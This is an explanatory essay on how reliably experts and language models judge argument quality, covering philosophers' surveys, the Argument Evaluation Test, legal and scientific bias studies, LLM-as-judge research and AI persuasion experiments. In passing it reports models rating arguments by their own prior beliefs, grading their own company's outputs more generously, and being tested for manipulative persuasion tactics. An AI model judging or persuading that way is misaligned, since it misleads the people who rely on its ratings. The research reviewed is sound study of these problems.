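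No single field covers the carbon-tax argument. A logician can spot a contradiction, but nearly every policy argument is invalid as stated, so her training will seldom help her choose between two competent arguments. An economist can estimate how far the tax would cut emissions and which households would pay, but she has no special knowledge of how much a poor family's income should count against the safety of people not yet born.

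Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that someone who understands moral concepts, knows the arguments and has time to think about them should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone who doesn't. This is plausible, and a moral philosopher will certainly know objections that most people have never heard. But nobody can check Singer's claim against a record of results, as one can check a weather forecaster's predictions. A researcher would already have to know the right moral verdicts to identify the philosophers who usually reach them.

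Judges in competitive debating have the most practice at comparing arguments for opposite conclusions. They are supposed to set aside their own opinions and decide which side argued better. But they may have to let a poor argument stand if the other team never answers it, so their task differs from rating how well a written text supports its conclusion.

### How far philosophers disagree

David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, and 1,785 replied. The table uses figures from their report *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023) to show the shares who accepted or leaned towards the main answers on some moral and political questions. Respondents could also choose several answers or reject them all, so the rows need not add up to 100%.

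| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Abortion in the first three months, with no special circumstances | Permissible 82%, impermissible 13% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible 75%, permissible 18% |
| Eating animals and animal products | Both permissible 48%, only animal products 27%, neither 18% |
| Economic system | Socialism 53%, capitalism 30% |
| Political philosophy | Egalitarianism 44%, communitarianism 27%, libertarianism 13% |
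| What makes actions right | Virtue 37%, duty 32%, consequences 31% |

These are positions on the questions, not ratings of arguments, so a philosopher who thinks abortion is permissible can still admire an argument against it. But the bottom row covers the theories philosophers use to decide what counts as a moral reason, and no theory has a majority. A philosopher who judges acts only by their consequences will find "We promised" a weaker reason than a colleague who believes in duties does, unless breaking the promise would do harm.

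Because the results are lopsided, a small panel could also leave out the minority view entirely. If a researcher picked eight respondents at random, there would be about a one in three chance that none of them leaned towards thinking early abortion impermissible. The members of such a panel might agree closely about which abortion arguments are good, as the ten supporters of the carbon tax did, but no one could tell whether they shared a bias.

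The majority of philosophers may be right, perhaps because they have considered the arguments more carefully than other people. The majority could also arise because people with particular views are more likely to become philosophers or answer surveys. A researcher who relies on the majority's opinion assumes that it is right, and so cannot present the ratings as neutral between the two sides.

Philosophical training also may not make moral judgments steadier. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups a series of moral scenarios in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as the other groups', and it even affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Reasonable differences in values can't explain an effect of order. But judging a scenario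 is different from judging an argument, and philosophers may well be better at judging arguments.

### The Argument Evaluation Test

The best-known test scored against experts' judgments is the Argument Evaluation Test. Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced it in *Reasoning Independently of Prior Belief and Individual Differences in Actively Open-Minded Thinking* (1997) to measure how well people judge arguments when they have opinions about the conclusions.

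1. Participants say how far they agree with a series of claims.
2. They then read 23 short exchanges about those claims. In each one, a fictional person called Dale states a belief and gives a reason for it, a critic objects, and Dale replies.
3. Participants assume that the facts in the exchange are correct and rate the strength of Dale's reply from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong).

*How to test rationality?*, a discussion on an online philosophy forum, includes the last item in full. Dale wants the government to continue developing a fuel-efficient jet engine because it could save $1.5 billion over ten years. The critic answers that finishing the project will cost more than $2 billion. Dale replies that the government has already spent $4 billion, so it would be foolish to stop and waste the money.

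This is the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of treating money that can't be recovered as a reason to spend more. If the government stops now, it loses $4 billion. If it continues, it spends at least another $2 billion to save $1.5 billion, and loses at least $4.5 billion in all.

Stanovich and West wrote the items and at first judged the strength of the replies by their own intuition. Eight experts then rated every reply, and the median of their ratings became the scoring key. Six of the experts were philosophers, three from the University of Toronto and three from the University of California, Berkeley. The other two were Stanovich and West, who are psychologists, although Deans-Browne and colleagues call all eight philosophy experts. The median correlation between two experts' ratings was 0.74, so one expert's ratings typically accounted for a little over half of the variation in another's.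 Stanovich and West agreed with the philosophers about as well as the philosophers agreed with one another.

To score a participant, Stanovich and West fitted an equation to that person's 23 ratings:

rating = constant + *a* × experts' rating + *b* × participant's own belief

The method first puts the ratings and beliefs on a common scale, so that *a* and *b* are comparable. A participant with a high *a* rates replies much as the experts do, while one with a high *b* rates replies higher when they defend claims she already believes, even if the experts rate the replies equally. This is a clear improvement on counting how often someone matches the experts' ratings, because it estimates the influence of belief separately for each person.

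According to Deans-Browne and colleagues, participants' beliefs predicted their ratings more strongly than the experts' key did, and Thompson and Evans (2012) replicated the pattern. Which influence is larger must depend partly on how obvious the flaws are, as in the later experiments on everyday arguments. Stanovich and West, who were more interested in differences between participants, found that those with higher cognitive ability relied more on the quality of the reply. So did those who described themselves as willing to consider evidence against their own beliefs, even after cognitive ability was taken into account.

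### What the experts' ratings conceal

The jet-engine item received a median rating of 1.5. Since the eight experts could give only whole numbers, exactly four must have rated the reply 1 and the other four at least 2. A forum member thought the experts who chose 2 were wrong, because the reply is irrelevant to the critic's point. The same person argued that if ten mathematicians gave different answers to a sum, nobody would take the median as the correct one.

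This is a good objection to using a panel for the jet-engine item, because anyone can work out that Dale's reply fails, and the arithmetic is better evidence than eight votes. But the experts who chose "weak" and those who chose "very weak" may all have seen the fallacy and disagreed only about how harshly to mark it. Another member of the forum defended Dale by arguing that cancelling a project after spending $4 billion has consequences of its own. None of those consequences are in the text, so that reader was rating an argument with an extra premise, much as experts do when they fill in the missing step about the carbon tax.

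According to the same discussion, some items had a median of 2.5. For these items, four experts must have rated the reply weak or very weak, and four must have rated it strong or very strong. The "correct" rating is then one that no expert gave and no student can choose, and a student who agrees with one half of the panel gets the same credit as a student who agrees with the other half.

Possin (2014), in *Critique of the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal Test*, makes a related complaint about a commercial test. He argues that its ambiguous and misleading questions make it a poor measure of critical thinking. When a participant's answer differs from the answer key, the key can be wrong.

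### Whether the key contains the experts' own views

The jet-engine item has little to do with politics, but others are about gun control and capital punishment. In the capital punishment item, one of Dale's statements is that murderers get what they deserve. One forum member thought this must have been included for lack of anything better. Many philosophers who defend capital punishment would say the main reason for it is that murderers deserve it. If a critic objected that executions don't deter murder, such a philosopher could reply that deterrence was never the point, while someone who thinks punishment is only for preventing crime would say that Dale had changed the subject.

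An invented example shows how such views in the key affect the scores. Suppose all the experts share the same beliefs, and each adds half a point to a reply that defends a claim they accept and subtracts half a point from one that defends a claim they reject. Some participants adjust their ratings in the same way for their own beliefs, and others rate every reply exactly as it deserves. The last column gives *b* in points on the rating scale, where belief counts as +1 and disbelief as −1.

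| Participant's beliefs | Participant's real bias | Bias according to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the experts' | 0.5 | 0 |
| Same as the experts' | None | −0.5 |
| Opposite to the experts' | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Opposite to the experts' | None | 0.5 |

Scoring participants against the experts' key makes the biased participant who agrees with the experts appear perfectly fair and the fair participant who disagrees with them appear biased. These scoring errors would not cancel out in a larger sample if most participants leaned the same way as the panel.

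Stanovich and West's design gives them a fairly good reply. Their participants and experts took the facts for granted and judged only whether Dale's last remark answered the critic, not whether his belief was true or even whether his original reason was good. This removes most factual disputes and leaves less room for moral ones. On an item like the jet engine, it is hard to see how anyone's politics could lead them to rate Dale's last remark as good.

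A second reply is that students with higher cognitive ability agreed more with the key. This is some evidence that the experts had noticed real differences in quality, since there would be no obvious reason for the pattern if the key merely recorded the opinions of eight academics. But these students may also resemble academics in their education and opinions, and the two explanations are difficult to separate on the items about crime or guns.

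Later work by Stanovich and West limits what the second reply can prove. *On the Failure of Cognitive Ability to Predict Myside and One-Sided Thinking Biases* (2008) used arguments for and against positions on abortion and the drinking age, which experts had judged to be about equally strong. Students favoured arguments that agreed with them, and those with higher cognitive ability did so about as much as the rest. Ability seems to help people notice flaws without making them fairer to the other side, as Wolfe and Kurby also found with questions from the law-school test. Cleverness alone is therefore little reason to think that experts are an exception.

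The objection is therefore strongest when a panel compares arguments for opposite conclusions. Supporters and opponents of legal abortion rated the same texts differently, so the finding that students favour their own side holds even if the experts were wrong to call the arguments equal. But a claim that the best argument for legal abortion is as good as the best one against it would rest entirely on the panel's judgment. Researchers could easily check whether the experts' own opinions predict their ratings by asking for their opinions on each issue.

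### Scientists judging studies

Some evidence suggests that expertise helps people evaluate arguments. The British Psychological Society describes a comparison in which psychologists evaluated arguments better than students did. It suggests that the psychologists did better because they could ignore what they already knew and judge an argument on its merits. It also notes that the arguments were related to psychology, so the psychologists might do less well in other fields.

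Scientists do not always judge evidence independently of their beliefs, even within their field. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993), Jonathan Koehler reported an experiment with advanced graduate students in the sciences and a survey of practising scientists. The practising scientists included parapsychologists, who study phenomena such as telepathy, and sceptics who doubted that such phenomena exist. Both the students and the practising scientists evaluated research reports whose results either agreed or disagreed with their beliefs.

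The graduate students and the practising scientists gave higher ratings to the reports that agreed with them. Graduate students with stronger beliefs showed a larger effect. In both studies, the effect was larger for general judgments, such as how relevant a report was or how good its methods were, than for specific ones, such as whether the researchers had assigned participants to groups properly.

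This pattern can be rational, as it was for the two raters who judged the economist's reliability. But if it is, a scientist's rating of "quality" depends partly on how likely she thinks the result is, so it isn't a rating of the methods alone. The effect was smaller for specific judgments, which suggests that panels would do better with narrow questions. Someone must still decide how much each answer matters, and that decision could reintroduce the effect.

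### Judges applying the law

The strongest evidence that professional training can protect judgment comes from law. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Dan Kahan, David Hoffman, Danieli Evans and colleagues (2016) tested 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the American public. They measured participants' cultural values, which predict opinions on many political disputes, then asked them how certain laws applied to particular cases.

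In one case, participants had to decide whether people who left reusable water containers in a desert had broken a law against littering. Some participants read that the people were helping migrants who had entered the country illegally. Others read that they were building a fence to keep migrants out. The legal question was the same in both versions, so a difference in participants' decisions would suggest that they were responding to the people's political cause.

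The public's answers depended on whether the cause suited their values, and the law students' answers did only slightly less. The judges' and lawyers' answers showed no such influence, even though the judges' values divided them on climate change and marijuana legalisation much as the public's did. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience protect people from this bias, but only when they are reasoning about law.

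If that is right, the judges avoided bias because they had learned a way of deciding what a statute covers and used it, not because they had moderate opinions or were unusually fair-minded. The same judges might do no better than anyone else at rating moral arguments for legalising marijuana. The law students' results also suggest that a little training isn't enough, although the groups differed in age and much else besides experience.

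The study used short problems with nothing at stake, and the evidence from real courts is less reassuring. *Are Judges Political?* (Sunstein, Schkade, Ellman and colleagues, 2006) compared the votes of US federal appeals judges appointed by Republican and Democratic presidents. The two groups voted differently in areas such as affirmative action and environmental regulation, but not in criminal appeals. In many of the cases that reach these courts, the law allows more than one answer, and judges may need their values to choose between them. This is compatible with what Kahan and colleagues found.

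### Economists and famous names

Economists share methods and a technical vocabulary, which might make them a good panel on the carbon tax. In *Who Said or What Said?* (2023), Mohsen Javdani and Ha-Joon Chang tested whether economists judge a statement by its content. They showed 2,425 economists in 19 countries statements by prominent economists and asked how much they agreed with each one. For each statement, they randomly showed each participant the name of a mainstream figure, the name of a less mainstream figure with a different ideology, or no name.

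Participants agreed less with a statement when the experimenters replaced the mainstream name with the other one or removed it. Yet 82% said that people should pay attention only to a statement's content. The effect of changing the name differed considerably between economists on the left and right.

Trusting a better source can be reasonable, so Javdani and Chang tested whether participants were using the names as information. They reasoned that economists who did so would feel less confident without a trusted name, and that specialists in a subject would rely on names less than other economists did. They found neither pattern and concluded that ideology or deference to authority was distorting the judgments.

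Deference probably explains part of the result, because removing a mainstream name lowered agreement even when nobody with a rival ideology took its place. The experiment also measured agreement with statements rather than the quality of the reasons for them. It still gives a reason to hide authors' names from expert panels, even if the panelists insist that names don't affect them.

### Research teams producing the evidence

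Panel experts also need to judge an argument's factual premises, and for that they rely on research by people who may have strong opinions. George Borjas and Nate Breznau examined this problem in *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* (2024). They used an earlier experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams received the same data and were asked whether immigration affects public support for social welfare programmes. The researchers had first stated their views on immigration policy.

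The teams produced 1,253 statistical models, whose results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it had a more positive effect on support for welfare than teams that opposed it did. Borjas and Breznau traced the difference to choices about how to analyse the data. Each team could probably have defended its choices, so a reader of a single paper would have struggled to spot the pattern.

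By contrast, the original analysis of the experiment, *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty* (Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues, 2022), reported that researchers' beliefs and expertise barely predicted their results. More than 95% of the variation in the numerical results remained unexplained.

Both findings can be true, because ideology may shift the average result of teams with strong opinions while explaining little of the variation between teams. The researchers' opinions were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the teams could also explain the shift. For a panel, the larger worry may be that competent experts with identical data can reach opposite answers for reasons that have little to do with politics. A specialist who confidently marks a factual premise as true may be relying on a result that another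 careful team would not have obtained.

### When professional rules help

Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues from evidence on cognitive biases that experts are vulnerable to much the same biases as novices. He concludes that we are not justified in treating an expert's judgment as evidence for a claim. That conclusion is too general, because the judges and lawyers did resist bias, though only on a task for which their profession had taught them shared rules. A statistician who checks whether a study's sample could support its conclusion is in a similar position.

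Philosophers also agree that an argument should be consistent, avoid assuming its conclusion and answer the obvious objections. These rules should help them recognise a contradiction or an appeal to sunk costs whatever their politics, and perhaps notice when they are treating an opponent's argument unfairly. But they have no accepted rule for weighing future hardship against present hardship.

Experienced judgment may not make up for the lack of a rule. Experience teaches people to weigh things well in fields where they later find out whether they were right, as doctors often do. A philosopher who has weighed the interests of future people against those of the poor for thirty years has had practice but no such feedback. She may have learned to state her view precisely and defend it against every objection, and a colleague with the opposite view may have done the same.

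### What a panel's agreement can support

The strength of raters' agreement as evidence of an argument's quality depends on which side they support. In the earlier illustration of leniency, a rater accepted 80% of the good arguments for her own side and 40% of the bad ones, compared with 60% and 20% for the other side. When she accepts an argument, the likelihood ratio in favour of its being good is therefore 80 ÷ 40, or 2, if it supports her own side and 60 ÷ 20, or 3, if it supports the other. An opponent's praise is thus stronger evidence for an argument than a supporter's, while a supporter's rejection is stronger evidence against it than an opponent's.

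High marks from every member of a uniform panel can be much weaker evidence than they look, because experts who trained together or share a moral theory may make the same mistakes. Suppose one supporter's approval doubles the odds that an argument is good. If eight supporters judged independently, their unanimous approval would multiply the odds by 2⁸, or 256. If all eight would always give the same verdict, their approval would only double the odds.

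A researcher has good grounds for calling an argument weak when experts who disagree about its conclusion agree that it has a serious flaw. A one-sided panel, like the invented panel of carbon-tax supporters, can usually rank arguments only if they support the same conclusion and rest on similar values. If a panel with members from both sides agreed that one side's best argument was stronger than the other's, their agreement could offer some support for that claim.

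Readers can judge a panel only if the study tells them enough about it. The most useful facts are these:

- how the researchers chose the experts, how many declined, and whether any of them wrote the arguments;
- each member's field, and which part of the argument that field covers;
- each member's position on the issue, and any public campaigning or financial interest;
- the exact question, and whether the experts knew who had written each text;
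- whether they rated the arguments separately or discussed them first;
- every individual rating, including any that the researchers excluded.

A panel member's position on the issue being argued matters more than her party. Two economists who vote the same way may disagree about a carbon tax, and two philosophers who think capital punishment is wrong may disagree about eating meat. Researchers should ask for experts' positions on each issue separately, preferably some time before the rating task, so that the experts have less reason to make their ratings fit an opinion they have just stated.

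## Language models as raters of arguments

Balanced panels of experts are slow and expensive to recruit, so many researchers now use a large language model, the kind of program behind modern chatbots, to rate arguments. A model can rate thousands of arguments cheaply and gives nearly the same ratings when the process is repeated. Its ratings can also look neutral because it isn't a member of any party or campaign.

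Early results were encouraging. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) found that models rated arguments consistently and agreed moderately well with experts on most dimensions of quality. Adding models to a group of human annotators also raised the group's agreement, but the invented carbon-tax panels showed that higher agreement doesn't always mean better ratings.

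### Turning a model's answers into scores

The simplest method is to give the model a text, a definition of quality and a scale. Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, told six models to evaluate debate replies critically, score them from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and explain each score briefly.

The other common method is to show the model two arguments and ask which is better. Researchers then turn many such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each argument a strength, γ:

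probability that A beats B = γ(A) ÷ [γ(A) + γ(B)]

Suppose a model prefers argument A to B in 75% of comparisons and B to C in two-thirds of them. If C has a strength of 1, B must have a strength of 2 and A 6. The formula then predicts that A will beat C six times out of seven. Real comparisons are rarely this consistent, so a computer looks for the strengths that fit them best.

With pairwise comparisons, a rater doesn't have to decide what a score of 4 means, but the agreement effect remains. If a model's bias towards a carbon tax doubles the odds that it picks the argument in favour, that argument will be scored as twice as strong as an equally good argument against the tax.

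### How closely models match human raters

In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) tested 12 models on 13,952 pairs of arguments about 20 debate topics. The best model, a 2024 version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, gave the same answer as a crowd worker 53% of the time when the choices were A, B or a tie. Random answers matched 36% of the time, and always answering "A" matched 47%.

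Ocampo and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.493 for this model. Kappa is meant to measure agreement beyond chance, so random answers should score about zero, but they report 0.286 for the random answers. The percentages are therefore easier to interpret. Only one worker judged each pair, and individual crowd workers agreed so little in the debate-post corpus that a second worker might not have matched the first much better than the model did.

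Other comparisons give very different impressions:

- In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model agreed with the majority of human raters about which argument was more persuasive 72% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other only 56% of the time. This flatters the model, because a majority is less noisy than an individual. On average, 65% of the raters sided with the majority, which is a fairer comparison.
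- In *Belief Engine* (2026), a model correctly identified which side 94 of 97 arguments supported, but the correlation between its strength scores and crowd ratings of quality was only 0.09.

de Wynter and Yuan (2025) studied whole debates in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* and reached one of the most pessimistic conclusions. They collected 51 debates, most of them between a person and a model. Five professional annotators, who did not know that some of the debaters were models, judged the reasons, the strength of the arguments and the winner. Four other models then did the same task: GPT-4o and Phi-3.5 MoE from 2024, and o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 from 2025.

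GPT-4o's agreement with humans reached a weighted kappa of 0.6 on whether the reasons were consistent and whether they were relevant, while Phi-3.5 MoE's was 0.0 on several questions. De Wynter and Yuan describe the agreement between models and humans as near chance, which fits Phi-3.5 MoE better than GPT-4o. The humans agreed closely with one another about the arguments (0.86) but much less about who had won (0.41). A model could therefore differ from the annotators about the winner about as much as they differed among themselves.

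The models also had faults that are evident even if the human ratings are unreliable. They picked the second debater as the winner 62% of the time on average, compared with 37% for the humans. The second debater was usually a model, so the judging models may have favoured either the second position or machine-written text. They chose the debater whose arguments they had scored higher only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for the humans. In the version published in 2026, de Wynter and Yuan conclude that models cannot show that they understand argument quality.

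The six language models that Miyaguchi and Johnston used as judges did badly on a criterion called Quality, which covers whether a reply is true and supported by evidence. Official annotators had approved 24% of all replies on Quality, but only 15% to 18% of the replies that a model approved, depending on the model. In one debate, a system that was supposed to oppose the user argued for the user's position, that the Earth is not flat. The annotators failed this reply on all four criteria, but all six models passed it on all four.

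However, the annotators may have judged Quality by an unusual standard. They approved every reply from the organisers' own simple debating system but at most 31% of the replies from any of the six models. Miyaguchi and Johnston recommend separate scores for factual accuracy, valid reasoning and support from evidence.

### Statements with no reasons at all

The clearest way to test whether a model's beliefs affect its ratings is to have it rate statements that contain no argument. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models rate persuasiveness from 1 to 7. The statement "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" received a 1. With "cannot" in place of "can", it received a 6, and the model's explanation credited the statement with "reliance on evidence and scientific consensus". Human raters gave both statements a 1, since neither offers a reason.

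Zahraei and colleagues found this effect, which they call prior prejudice, in all 15 models they tested. The table shows how much higher some of the models rated the negated versions of harmful claims.

| Model | Released | Average gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 2024 | 2.56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2025 | 2.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 1.86 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2025 | 1.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 1.68 |
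| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | 1.05 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2025 | 0.78 |

These statements contain no evidence that a rater could have honest grounds to doubt, unlike the unwelcome study in the example of the economist. A model might take "persuasive" to mean "likely to be believed", which would justify some of the gap. The researchers tried to rule this out by telling models to judge the rhetoric whether or not they agreed. None of their four prompts removed the effect for harmful claims or misinformation, and the instruction to ignore agreement made it worse in 35% to 43% of conditions.

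When models explained their high scores, in 88% of cases they acknowledged that the statement lacked evidence but scored it highly anyway, often because it was generally accepted. In signal detection terms, these models noticed the flaw but were lenient about it. *BiasScope* (2026) lists a related problem, "fallacy-oversight bias", which is close to belief bias in people. A judge model with this bias looks only at whether the conclusion is correct and misses faulty reasoning.

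To find out where the effect comes from, Zahraei and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, after each of three training stages.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Gap, harmful claims | Gap, misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | 1.97 | 2.44 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of answers, one marked as better | 2.44 | 3.29 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Tasks whose answers a program can check | 2.38 | 3.14 |

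The gap was already large after the first stage, grew most in the second and barely changed in the third. The researchers conclude that the training data, rather than the training method, caused the gap. But both the data and the method changed from stage to stage, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

A second experiment gives better evidence that training can cause the effect. The researchers trained OLMo 3 7B on 1,002 documents praising an invented person, Dr. Soriel Anvik. The model's rating of "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its rating of one strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on 836 critical documents had the reverse effect. The ratings quoted here are extreme cases, and the average shifts were between one and two points. Since Anvik doesn't exist, the shifts could not have come from facts about him in the model's earlier training data.

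Zahraei and colleagues also compared well-written essays that had the same structure but opposite conclusions. Gemma 2 9B scored the essays for harmful claims 3.40 points lower, GPT-4o mini 2.76 points lower and Llama 3.1 8B only 0.24 points lower. These results are weaker evidence of bias than the results for bare statements, because an essay for a false conclusion usually needs a false premise, and a careful rater should mark that down.

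Most of these results concern claims that nearly all experts reject, so they don't show how large the effect would be for arguments about a carbon tax or abortion. Some of the examples do involve values. GPT-4o mini refused to say whether atheists or Jews were more moral, but when the researchers asked it to rate the persuasiveness of "Atheists are moral" and "Jews are moral", it gave the first a 5 and the second a 2.

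### Arguments that people had already labelled strong or weak

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four experiments on political opinion with ten models in place of the human participants. In one of the original experiments, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) presented arguments for and against oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a proposal to give legal status to some immigrants who came to the United States as children. The arguments were already labelled "strong" or "weak". A rater who follows the labels should score a strong argument well above a weak opposing one, whether the strong one is for or against the policy.

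| Model | Released | Topic on which ratings broadly followed the labels | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | Neither | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | Neither | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | Neither | 0.38 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Drilling | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | DREAM Act | 0.23 |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | Neither | 0.52 |
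| Mistral Small 4 | March 2026 | Drilling | 0.45 |

The other three models, Mixtral 8x7B (2023), Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025), declined to answer too often to be included in this comparison. Such refusals may also cause researchers to lose ratings on the issues where raters disagree most.

Pate and colleagues conclude that models cannot accurately assess the strength of arguments. But the labels record which arguments appealed to people in pretests, so O'Keefe's charge of circularity applies to them too, and a model that disagrees with a label is not necessarily wrong. A model could also distinguish strong arguments from weak ones and still fail this test because it favours one side. The correlations are flawed too, because the human participants sometimes followed their party and a fair rater should not match them exactly.

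Another of the experiments can be used to check the models' ratings without labels. Participants in every condition read the same arguments about tax cuts or an education bill, but the researchers varied which party endorsed the policy and how important or polarised the issue seemed. A rater who judged only the arguments would give much the same scores in every condition. Most models' scores varied a great deal, except those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral Small 4. This variation is stronger evidence of unreliable rating than the mismatch with the labels.

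### Political slant and newer models

Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democrats rather than Republicans because earlier research had found that most models lean left. That lean doesn't necessarily mean that models grade left-wing arguments more generously, and the 2026 tests of political slant in judge models mostly don't measure this.

In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three judges scored replies on a political scale where positive numbers meant left-leaning. They gave a left-leaning reply an average of 50, a right-leaning one −62 and a supposedly balanced one 16. Either the judges misplaced the centre or the balanced reply leaned left, and we can't tell which from a single reply. The judges agreed closely with one another (kappa of 0.84 to 0.91), but they could all have been wrong about the centre.

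*Poli-Bias* (2026) used models to judge whether other models treated countries differently in international conflicts. Hiding the countries' names barely changed the scores, which suggests that the judging models had little bias for or against particular countries. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), all the judging models rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia, but they differed widely in how strict they were. Scores from different models are therefore hard to compare directly, even when the models produce the same ranking.

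Newer and more capable models seem to avoid some of the cruder errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the weakest judge changed 32% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, while the stronger judges changed 12% to 15%. These models were judging how well answers followed instructions, not rating arguments. But *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model when it came out in February 2025, remained highly susceptible to several of the 12 judging biases tested.

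The evidence on prior beliefs shows no clear improvement over time. The two models with the largest gaps in the table of bare statements came out in 2024 and 2025, as did the two with the smallest. Most of the models in these experiments on arguments are small or more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

### Why consistent models are not independent raters

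In Ocampo and colleagues' experiment, fewer than 7.75% of answers changed when a model repeated the task, so little of a model's rating is random. The rating could still be unfair, because every run uses the same trained model. If training has biased the model towards the carbon tax, that bias will be present in every run, much as the ten supporters on the invented panel had perfect reliability and the same bias.

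Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that *n* judges are worth when the average correlation between their errors is *r*:

effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, the same figure that Hossain and colleagues report. A hundred such judges would be equivalent to 4.6, and adding more could never raise the figure above 4.8. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones, and the panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member.

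Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and then go through similar further training, so they can pick up the same views. Hossain and colleagues found that errors overlapped even more among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. Models from the same company can be even more alike. In Miyaguchi and Johnston's study, the scores of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (both from May 2025) had a correlation of 0.84. The scores of judges based on a small Llama model correlated only weakly with those of the other judges and with one another, so much of their apparent independence may have been random error.

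Combining models can still be worthwhile. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) found that single models did about as well as people on tasks such as telling strong arguments from weak ones, and that their combined predictions did better than people. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) found only fair or moderate agreement among five models about which persuasion strategies a text used.

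Researchers estimate the number of effective judges by comparing models' answers with a reference answer, usually the correct one. A value-laden issue may have no such answer. If ten models all gave future hardship full weight when rating the carbon-tax argument, a researcher would see ten matching scores and no errors, even though a careful rater who gave it half weight would reach the opposite verdict.

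The overlap in models' errors matters particularly when a model wrote the arguments being rated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models as graders of other models' answers to questions with known solutions. The graders tended to mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake, and they gave especially inflated grades to models from their own company. If the same is true of arguments, a model will tend to overlook weak premises in a related model's arguments because it accepts those premises too.

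## What AI persuasion experiments have measured as argument quality

Experiments on AI persuasion measure how far a conversation changes people's minds. In the usual design, participants rate their agreement with a political statement, exchange messages with a chatbot that argues for or against it, and rate their agreement again. If their ratings move further than those of a comparison group, the chatbot was persuasive. That result doesn't reveal whether the chatbot gave good reasons. For that, researchers need a measure of the arguments, and they have three kinds to choose from:

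- **Features of the text.** They count something in the transcript, such as factual claims, or check whether the claims are true.
- **Recipients' ratings.** They ask the people who had the conversation how strong the arguments were.
- **Outside ratings.** They ask people or language models that took no part in the conversation to judge the arguments.

AI persuasion experiments have most commonly measured features of the text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) counted factual claims and checked their accuracy. A partly overlapping team, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), did the same in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* and added recipients' ratings. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind counted manipulative tactics.

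Outside ratings of quality are the rarest measure, and none of these researchers used them in their main analyses. The closest example is in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), where a language model scored 4,790 conversations on ten persuasion strategies. The scores measure how prominent each strategy was, so a conversation full of irrelevant statistics could score as highly for evidence as one full of relevant ones.

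### More claims, more persuasion

In three 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers gave the models different instructions, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral outlook, or simply to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to provide facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the instruction only to be as persuasive as possible.

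The researchers used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations, and assessed the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion (average correlation 0.76). Each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change. The correlation is very uncertain (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99), presumably because it compares a handful of instructions rather than thousands of individual conversations.

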